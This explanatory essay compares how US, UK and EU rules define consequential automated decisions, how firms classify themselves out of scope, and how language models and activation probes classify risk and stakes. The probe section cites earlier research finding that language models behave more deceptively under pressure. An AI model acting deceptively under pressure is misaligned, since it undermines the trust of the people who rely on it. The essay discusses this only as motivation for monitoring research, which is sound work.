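The ranking would probably count under Standard 1 if it influenced her choice at all. Under Standard 2 it might not count if she based her choice mostly on the résumés. That result would bring Colorado fairly close to California. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) supported Standard 2 because it thought Standard 1 would make nearly every model output in a credit decision material. The October interim draft adopted Standard 2, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

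Under both versions in the August notice, a ranking or score was also presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The employer could then offer evidence to the contrary. Crenshaw objects that the interim draft keeps this trigger, arguing that it treats correlation as causation, since a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree.

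The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the recruiter looks at the software's top 50 but picks 50 people on unrelated grounds. The software would also have rejected about 405 of the 450 people she turns down. When an employer rejects nearly everyone, agreement with the software is very weak evidence that it influenced the decisions.

But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence. Like the Bayreuth court's presumption about SCHUFA's clients, it puts that burden on the side that can meet it, because a recruiter can note her reasons for each rejection, while the applicant may not know there was a ranking.

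### An insurance quote

Suppose a woman asks for car insurance online, and software offers her a policy for $3,000 a year. Her neighbour, with a similar car and driving record, pays $1,500.

The decision fails the first step of California's test because insurance is not on the state's list, so it doesn't matter that no human was involved or that she may have to give up her car.

Colorado lists insurance, "including underwriting, pricing, coverage". A different price counts if it is "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" access to insurance. A premium twice the neighbour's could meet this condition, while an extra $20 a year almost certainly would not. The word "pricing" could be read to cover every quote, but that would make the condition about access pointless for insurance. Software alone set the price, so its influence is not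 in doubt.

The quote can therefore meet every part of Colorado's definition, but the new act will probably still not help the woman. Under the act, insurers count as compliant "in the practice of insurance" if they are subject to section 10-3-1104.9, an existing Colorado provision against unfair discrimination through algorithms and external data. Health care has a similar gap, because most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

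So two of Colorado's seven domains are much narrower in practice than on the list. A stakes classifier would be right to label the quote "consequential", but the insurer would need a separate check to find out whether it had to do anything.

### A rent increase set by software

Suppose a tenant pays $1,800 a month, and her landlord's software sets the rent at $2,200 when the lease comes up for renewal.

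Both states' rules cover only technology that processes personal data. Neither would apply if the software used only vacancy rates and neighbourhood prices, even if the tenant had to move out. So suppose it also used her payment history to predict how much rent she would tolerate.

In California, the rent increase concerns housing but probably isn't a "denial" of it, because she can keep the apartment if she pays. If she loses it solely because she doesn't pay, the exclusion for decisions based on receipt of payment applies. She could argue that a rent she can't afford amounts to a denial. That argument isn't absurd, but the regulations explicitly mention compensation for workers and contain nothing similar about rent.

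Colorado's clause on prices could cover the tenant's rent increase if the increase is "differentiated", meaning that she gets worse terms than similar tenants, and is likely to limit her access to housing. A landlord who raised everyone's rent by the same 22% would probably avoid the clause, even though more people would have to move. Whether an extra $400 a month limits one tenant's access also depends on her income. A classifier would need that information under an open standard too, so the list makes this decision only slightly easier to classify.

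In Colorado, a decision may still be covered even if a landlord approves the software's figure. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft rules from August, gives the example of an apartment building that uses software to score applicants and set their security deposits. An employee reviews the score and its inputs, but the landlord still has to explain a higher deposit to the applicant. In California, that employee's review could take the software outside the rules.

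### Why both states narrowed their rules

Colorado's 2024 act required organisations to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems, and take reasonable care. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the new act omits all of these requirements. The new list also leaves out legal services, which the 2024 act covered. The new act sets a stricter test for the technology's role in a decision, too. Under the old "substantial factor" standard, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a system only had to assist a decision and be able to alter it. Standard 2 also uses the word "substantial", but with a more demanding meaning.

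Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and one of the sponsors, presented the replacement as a way to keep up with the spread of AI. "Our laws must keep up to ensure transparency and protections against discrimination," Rodriguez said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This explains the duties that legislators kept. They dropped the 2024 act's risk-management and assessment duties, which businesses had criticised, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The act's text suggests that legislators also wanted to avoid duplication. For example, lenders that already send a sufficient notice under federal credit law do not have to send a second one.

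Businesses still consider the act too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision. Consumer groups want stronger rules, and the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for them at the October hearing.

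The clearest argument for stronger rules is timing. Colorado's detailed explanation can arrive up to 30 days after the decision, when somebody else may already have moved into the apartment. An impact assessment could have found the fault in the software before it rejected anyone. Applicants also cannot sue under the new act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. On the other hand, a company assessing its own product may find very little, and small landlords would have to pay for assessments too. Unlike California, Colorado sets no minimum size for the organisations it covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

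California narrowed its list before adopting it. CPPA (2025), a presentation for the agency's board, set out options that included deleting insurance, criminal justice, and the words "access to", and the final text omits all three. The agency estimated that limiting the scope of its regulations would cut businesses' ten-year compliance costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The regulations also cover cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the shorter list accounts for only part of that saving.

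Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the removal of insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from California's list. As an example of a decision that was still covered, it described a school using an algorithm to award a scholarship. But California's definition of education covers admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion, and does not mention scholarships. Colorado's draft rules treat the loss of a scholarship as a covered decision. The group misjudged what California's five domains include, and a model that has learned only the domain names will make the same mistake.

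### Are lists better instructions for a machine?

Lawyers would probably agree far more often on whether a decision concerns a job or a loan than on whether its effects are "similarly significant". That makes it easier to train a classifier to recognize listed decisions and to measure its mistakes.

But the lists correspond only loosely to how serious a decision is. Neither would cover the Austrian who was refused a €10 phone contract or a dialysis patient whose ride-hailing account is suspended. California and Colorado's draft rules both define financial services to include "installment payment plans". California's text therefore appears to cover a large shop's automated refusal to let a customer pay for $60 headphones in four instalments, though it doesn't cover the doubled insurance premium.

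Colorado excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, but only those that do not materially influence eligibility for, or access to, something in a covered domain. Refusing instalments for the headphones does materially influence eligibility or access, so the exclusion would not apply.

Words such as "materially" also reintroduce much of the vagueness that a list is meant to remove. Colorado's clause on prices is an open standard inside a list, and the dispute over negligible factors resembles the German one over decisive credit scores. The list still reduces how often anyone has to interpret those words, because a company can ignore them for decisions outside every listed domain.

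How much that helps depends on how many serious decisions fall outside the list. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are in a listed domain, and 20 of the other 9,700 are serious. A classifier that follows the list perfectly would miss all 20. One that applies an open standard and is right 80% of the time would catch 16 of them, but it would also raise 1,936 false alarms. If a trained reviewer needs an hour to check each flag, finding those 16 decisions would take roughly a year of one full-time employee's work.

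A company that operates in both Colorado and the EU could send every decision in a listed domain for closer checking and run the open European test on all the others. This would save some work on loans and job applications, but the company would still have to judge the seriousness of everything else. It couldn't apply the European test only to decisions on the list, because the list leaves out the phone contract.

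## When organisations decide for themselves whether the rules apply

Whether legislators write a list or an open standard, the first person to apply it usually works for the organisation that would have to comply. An employer that decides a law covers its hiring software may have to pay for an audit, write notices and answer objections. If it decides the law doesn't apply, it can carry on as before, often without having to tell anybody that it considered the question. If that decision is wrong, a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the employer made an honest mistake or is avoiding the rules.

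### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023 (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Under the law, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The legal definition of such a tool, whose opening RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes, starts very broadly with "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. It then narrows sharply. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's 2023 rules recognise only three ways of doing this. The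 employer:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

An employer that combines a software score with an interview can take itself out of the law's scope by deciding that the interview counts for more. Outsiders can't see the weights, which may not reflect how much each part affects the result. Suppose the software score counts for 40% and the interview for 60%, both marked out of 100. The software's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, but the interviewers give most people between 70 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two marks are unrelated, the software accounts for about 92% of the variation in the total, so it largely determines who comes top despite its lower weight.

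An employer could also split the software's output into separate scores. If three scores count for 20% each and the interview for 40%, no single score outweighs the interview, although software supplies 60% of the mark. A court might well reject such an obvious workaround, but someone would have to discover it first.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

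Some of the other 373 employers may have had no duty to post an audit. They might not use hiring software at all, or might use it in a way that falls outside the definition. Their websites would look exactly like those of employers who were ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance", where employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them that a missing audit doesn't prove a breach.

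The audits that employers did publish raise a similar problem. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often, so a tool that selects 30% of men and 21% of women has a ratio of 0.7 for women. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 could also have decided that its recruiters didn't rely on the tool enough for the rules to apply, and left the audit unpublished. The city's rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

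The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate, a compliance website, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The difference suggests that the department's checks weren't thorough. It doesn't show that half the companies broke the law, because the breaches were only potential and one company could account for several.

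The department also had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and handled complaints inconsistently, but has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect if few people complain about the employers who commit the most serious breaches.

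### British employers who thought software only advised them

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. More than 30 employers had volunteered to explain their recruitment to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" with significant effects, and that they lack some of the safeguards British law requires.

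Most of the employers had believed their tools were decision support, according to Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*. This looks like an honest mistake, because a company that knew it was breaking the law would have been unwise to volunteer to discuss it with the regulator.

The mistake is also easy to make from inside a company. A recruiter who spends two weeks reading applications remembers the decisions she made, but she never sees the applicants the software had already rejected. If someone asks whether people make the hiring decisions, she will sincerely say yes. The ICO says an employer has to apply human involvement consistently to every candidate within a hiring stage.

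The study can't show how common the mistake is, because the ICO gives no percentage and did not carry out an audit or investigation. Employers who volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the problem may be worse among other employers. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO ordered some employers to fix their practices and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

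### The AI Act's list and the way off it

Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products, companies classify whole systems before selling or using them. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The company that builds a listed system (the "provider") must manage risks and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

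The list covers some systems that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. The Act, however, covers only AI systems, meaning roughly software that infers how to produce its outputs. A simple formula that rejects every applicant without a driving licence could therefore make automated decisions under the GDPR without being an AI system.

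Article 6(3) then lets a provider declare that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* sets out four conditions, of which the provider needs only one. In hiring, they might apply to software that:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format;
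- improves the result of a finished human activity, such as correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task, such as translating applications before anyone assesses them.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Most of the tools that applicants worry about therefore cannot be exempted, because software that ranks applicants by predicted performance profiles them by using their personal data to evaluate them. A provider could not avoid this by calling the ranking preparation for the recruiter's decision, because the rule on profiling overrides all four conditions for exemption.

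#### What the exemption costs

A provider that uses the exemption has to document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The package became law in July 2026 with the requirement still in place, though Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists changes to registration among its contents. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), which the compliance vendor Secure Privacy published the day after the amendment took effect, still lists a documented assessment and a database entry as the requirements for using the exemption.

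Registration partly solves New York's problem, because a provider that claims the exemption has to do so publicly, where a journalist or a regulator can find the claim and challenge it. But a provider that decides its product was never on the list doesn't need the exemption and registers nothing. A company that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off arguing that its tool is not for recruitment than that it is a harmless recruitment tool.

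The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Providers make this assessment themselves, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. But if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose.

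These guidelines are not binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The duties themselves have also been delayed. Those for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the readiness of supporting measures, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators explain the delay in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), saying that technical standards and national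 authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Act also has a transitional rule that gives providers a reason to launch early. The Act generally covers systems already on the market at the cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid coverage by selling a hiring tool before the deadline and leaving its design alone. Software companies usually want to update their products, so this may soon become inconvenient, but the rule gives them a reason to describe each update as minor.

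### Do people and models assign the same risk class?

Letting providers classify their own systems matters partly because people do not always reach the same answer from the same facts. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts received the output of an AI tool that had read the documentation of two open-source systems. All five considered the first, a hiring tool, high-risk. Three considered the second, a segmentation tool, high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell. The answer depended on the Act's rule about biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural features. Two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support applying that rule.

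The AI tool had tried to establish 44 facts about each system from its documents, but 38 remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other. So the experts may have disagreed less because of the law than because the developers had written down so little.

The experts also judged whether the facts that the tool did propose were right, and said yes 62 times out of 72, or 86%. Two people who each say yes 86% of the time at random will agree with each other about 76% of the time, so researchers correct for chance with a statistic called alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here alpha was −0.03, and the experts who objected to something mostly objected to different things.

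The largest study is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified 628 German AI startups. An OpenAI search model collected 2,451 uses of AI from their websites. Five language models then assigned each use a risk class by majority vote, and two human reviewers checked the result. For each startup, the study kept the highest-risk use.

The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, because information was missing or the answer depended on where a customer would use the product. For the remaining 559, the models' label matched the final human label in 501 cases, or 89.6%. The errors went almost entirely in one direction:

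| Final human label | Models said high-risk | Models said transparency duties only | Models said low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties only | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models missed no high-risk startup, but 55 of the 197 they flagged as high-risk were false alarms. The reviewers saw the models' label and reasons before giving their own. The same result against independent human labels would be excellent for a first screening, but an unsure reviewer will often accept a plausible answer, so the study mainly measured how often people overturned the models. The researchers had also refined the models' instructions after seeing which types of use the models got wrong. Neither the models nor the reviewers considered the Article 6(3) exemption, the part of the test that providers have most reason to interpret too broadly.

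The Institute concluded that about 25% of the startups were high-risk, and that the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15% did not apply to German AI startups. But the two figures may not conflict, because the Commission estimated the share of AI applications that were high-risk, while the study classified each startup by its riskiest application. If 7% of applications were high-risk and every startup had four unrelated applications, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk application. The true share of high-risk applications is probably higher than 7%, because a startup's products usually resemble one another.

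Smaller tests give similar accuracy. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers 85% of the time. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which uses generated scenarios, the system tested found 88% of the high-risk cases, and 82% of the cases it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It had more trouble separating the two lowest classes, which the Act defines less clearly.

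The five models in the German study date from around early 2025, and current ones would probably interpret the Act more accurately. But that wouldn't help much with the 69 startups whose websites omitted the deciding fact. One sold battery-analysis software, which might be high-risk if a customer used it for safety in critical infrastructure. A model can't tell from the startup's home page how a customer plans to use the software, however well it understands the law.

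### Telling a mistake from avoidance

People who classify their own products make many honest mistakes. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of one very large company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire about the AI Act, and watched 11 of them do it. These users struggled with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". Legislators have since rewritten the definition of a safety component in the 2026 amendment because the old one did not provide "the necessary clarity".

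Only half of the respondents to a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own. Of the 67 employees who used it unobserved, 9% clicked to see how to contact an expert, although the group rated having an expert available very highly. Perhaps the others didn't need help, but some may have misread a question without realising it.

When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several of the observed users thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and this often led them to the wrong class. Considering misuse would tend to make a product look more dangerous than it was, so this was probably an error rather than an attempt to save their employer money by avoiding the rules.

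Honest mistakes should include some false alarms, where an organisation applies the rules to a system they don't cover, while avoidance produces only missed cases. If a company has classified 40 borderline systems and found every one ordinary, an auditor has good reason to look more closely. This doesn't prove avoidance, because many organisations can make the same honest mistake, and one can make it repeatedly. For example, if a vendor calls its ranking tool "decision support", 200 customers may copy the phrase in good faith.

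How a company responds when someone points out the mistake is better evidence of whether it misunderstood the law. The British companies that acted on the ICO's recommendations behaved as one would expect if they had. A company does not have that excuse if it responds by changing the wording of its policy while its software keeps rejecting the same people in the same way.

A rejected applicant loses the same safeguards whether the company misunderstood the rules or was avoiding them, but the reason matters when choosing a remedy. Clearer guidance and worked examples can correct an honest mistake, but a company that is avoiding the law will mostly learn from them which phrases to use.

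### Common ways around the rules

#### A reviewer in name only

The simplest way to try to avoid the rules is to have a person approve whatever the software recommends. European and British regulators don't count this as human involvement, and the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers were competent. Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't help the company under the AI Act either, because a listed tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. New York's rules also cover this case in principle, since a recruiter who considers only the score is relying on the output alone.

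Proving that a reviewer is nominal is difficult. Privacy Track asks whose decision it is when a recruiter can reject someone with a click and seldom has grounds to overrule the software. A recruiter who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be careless, or the software may be good. An employer could test this by adding 20 fictional applications with plainly wrong recommendations to the queue. If the recruiter accepts 19 of those recommendations, the review is nominal.

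#### A new name for the output

A vendor might try to avoid the rules by renaming its "candidate score" a "match insight", or by replacing the number with a green or red badge. This shouldn't work in New York, where the definition includes classifications and recommendations as well as scores. A vendor might also write in its terms of service that customers must not use the product for hiring. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a statement is "insufficient" if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use, so it won't help a vendor whose website shows a recruiter sorting applicants.

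A written summary is harder to classify. If a language model reads each application and writes 200 words about the candidate, with no score or recommendation, New York's phrase "simplified output" fits the result poorly. But if the model describes one applicant as "a proven leader" and another as "still developing", the recruiter will know whom to call. Under the AI Act, writing such a summary probably counts as profiling because the software evaluates the applicant, so the vendor could not use the exemption. The sensible test is whether the summaries change what the recruiter does, which an employer could measure by withholding them for a random tenth of applicants.

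#### A decision split between firms

One firm can score job applicants, a recruitment agency can draw up a shortlist, and the employer can choose from it. Each can then say that someone else made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in the SCHUFA case by treating a score as the decision itself if the recipient draws strongly on it.

Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, the provider's duties can also pass to another firm if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could therefore become a provider, even if the chatbot's developer had excluded that use.

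A provider might instead split a single product into small parts and claim the exemption for each. Suppose five filters each remove one applicant in five. None of them looks decisive, but together they reject about two thirds of the applicants. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the exemption is not available for complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions, so the authority should assess the five filters together. It can only do that if it knows all five exist, and if they belong to different firms, each firm may know only about its own.

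### The 2027 action on recruitment

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its next coordinated enforcement action. The authorities will examine tools that screen candidates and how employers comply with Article 22 and the related right of access. The action will start during 2027, and each national authority decides whether to take part. Because the action is based on the GDPR, it can start before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December of that year.

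Its value will depend largely on what the authorities ask. If they ask employers whether they make solely automated decisions, many will sincerely answer no, as the British employers would have done. It would be more useful to ask how many applicants the employer rejected at each stage, how many of those applications a person opened before the rejection, and how often that person departed from the software's recommendation. The authorities could then classify the decisions themselves. They could also compare the employer's records with what it told rejected applicants who asked for an explanation.

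## An experiment: reading high stakes from a model's internal states

The language models that sorted German startups into risk classes had plenty of time to process each company's website. In a live chatbot, having another language model check every message first is slow and takes a lot of computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained and tested activation probes, which need much less computation. These small classifiers use numbers the chatbot's model has already calculated while processing the message.

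The researchers wanted to find conversations where a language model's mistakes would have serious consequences, not to apply data protection law. Part of their motivation was earlier research that had found that models behave more deceptively under pressure. They define a high-stakes interaction as a context indicating that a model's actions or outputs "could lead to substantial real-world consequences", such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. In their summary of the work, they use the phrase "significant harm" instead. Both phrases are about as vague as "similarly significantly affects", so the experiment is a good test of whether a small classifier can learn a vague idea of seriousness from examples.

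### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. A token's activation also reflects the tokens before it, so "freeze" has a different activation in a message about a bank account than in a recipe. The main experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation.

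A linear probe has one weight for each of the 8,192 numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. The simplest version then averages the scores across the text and converts the average into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ((θ·a₁ + θ·a₂ + … + θ·a_S) / *S*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *S* is the number of tokens, a₁ is the activation of the first token, and θ is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until high-stakes texts get values near 1 and low-stakes texts get values near 0.

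Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. A message consists of the tokens "evicted", with activation (2, 1), and "tomorrow", with activation (0.6, 0.8). Their scores are 2.5 and 0.5, which average 1.5. The formula converts this average into 0.82.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining the token scores:

- The mean probe averages them, as above.
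- The max probe keeps only the highest score. In the example, that is 2.5, or 0.92 after conversion.
- The last-token probe uses only the final token.
- The rolling-mean probe averages every run of 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.
- The softmax probe takes a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores count for more.
- The attention probe also takes a weighted average, but learns a second list of weights to determine how much each token counts. If it gave "evicted" 90% of the weight, the result would be 2.3, or 0.91 after conversion.

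The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. The researchers say this is because stakes often depend on the whole conversation. This seems plausible, since a message about a parking space and one about a deportation order can both end with "thanks in advance".

### Labels from a model that received no definition

The researchers needed thousands of texts labelled high-stakes or low-stakes to train the probes, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write them. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and type of impact. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in its composting project. GPT-4o then wrote about 8,000 messages that people in these situations might send,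 in four languages and with varied tone, length and style.

GPT-4o also scored the stakes in each text from 1 to 10 and rated its confidence in that score. The researchers dropped texts with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence rating below 8. They labeled the rest low-stakes (1 to 3) or high-stakes (8 to 10).

For this scoring, the researchers asked GPT-4o to "use your prior knowledge to make the best judgement". Their instructions did not define "high-stakes" or mention rights, contracts or decisions. The 17 types of impact used to generate the situations include financial consequences, permanent harm and loss of reputation, but not a change in someone's legal rights or status. The probes therefore learned GPT-4o's ordinary use of the phrase "high-stakes". The researchers acknowledge that the probes may simply replicate GPT-4o's interpretation.

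For testing, the researchers took texts from six existing datasets, labelled them with GPT-4o and again discarded the doubtful ones. This left 6,461 texts, and half of those from each dataset were high-stakes. To check the labels, the researchers scored 20 texts from each dataset themselves, with two people scoring each text. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78%.

That is decent agreement for such a vague concept, but the filter had removed the hardest texts. A loan advert aimed at someone in debt, or a rent increase that a tenant can only just afford, might well score 5 or 6 out of 10 and be removed. The test sets therefore contain few texts like the cases on which courts and regulators disagree.

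### How well the probes ranked the texts

The researchers' main measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. With 100 texts of each kind, there are 10,000 ways to pair a high-stakes text with a low-stakes one, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the probe gives the high-stakes text the higher score in 9,000 of them.

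The probes scored above 0.99 on new texts generated by GPT-4o and averaged about 0.916 on the six test sets. The attention probe reached 0.95 on conversations containing harmful requests (Anthropic HH-RLHF) and 0.90 on multilingual prompts written to provoke bad behaviour (Aya Redteaming). Probes on smaller models did slightly worse, averaging 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They mainly studied requests about chemical and biological weapons but also reran six kinds of probe on these test sets. They used a stricter measure, log-space AUROC, which is roughly the average share of high-stakes texts a probe catches as its false-alarm rate varies from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low rates. Guessing would score about 2% on this measure, compared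 with 50% on ordinary AUROC.

| Test set | Contents | Reviewers agreed with each other | Reviewers agreed with GPT-4o | Best log-space AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 85% | 93% | 90% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 85% | 92% | 80% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 80% | 89% | 77% |
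| ToolACE | Models using software tools | 79% | 87% | 56% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 58% | 75% | 29% |

(The MTS Dialog result rests on only 86 texts.)

Aya Redteaming and ToolACE have the lowest scores, probably for different reasons. Even the reviewers often disagreed about the Aya prompts, partly because many require cultural background knowledge. They agreed about as often on ToolACE as on the conversations with harmful requests, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the stakes in ToolACE can depend on where the model is running. Looking up a share price is routine for a curious student but may be high-stakes if an agent supplies the price to traders at a financial firm.

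#### Compared with language models

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with language models that were either prompted to classify the texts or fine-tuned (trained further) to do so on the same 8,000 examples. The probes did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest of these language models was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers report its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both above the probe's 0.916.

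Despite an AUROC above 0.9, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of the low-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the probe would raise 10 false alarms and miss 570 high-stakes texts. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They consider a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% acceptable if a flag only triggers a further check, and the probes catch substantially more at those rates. High-stakes texts are usually much rarer than the half used in these tests, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in practice.

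#### A weaker result on the same data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) retrained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with part of the original training data. Their attention probe scored 0.996 on new texts of the same kind but only 0.755 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. A simpler probe that averaged across tokens scored slightly higher on HH-RLHF, at 0.774.

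Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the smaller model is the most likely reason for the gap with the original result, but size can't be the whole explanation. He and colleagues used the same model and test set, and their best probe detected an average of 77% of the high-stakes texts at low false-alarm rates, which a probe with an AUROC of 0.774 could hardly do. He and colleagues combined activations from all layers, while Bajwa and Poesio used one layer and fewer training texts. Anyone building such a probe therefore needs to test it on their own texts, because a published score for the same model may be far too optimistic.

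### What it costs, and when to ask a larger model

The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a separate monitor, needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The 70-billion-parameter model needs more than eight million times as many as the probe.

This saving depends on access to the activations that the chatbot's model has already calculated to write its answer. An employer that uses a vendor's chatbot over the internet usually can't access them. The vendor can, but it may not know whether the employer will use the answer to reject somebody or to prepare a training course.

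Because the probe takes so little compute, an organisation can run it on every text and use a larger model only for doubtful cases. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by ranking the texts by probe score and sending those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model. They averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for these texts and used the probe's score alone for the rest.

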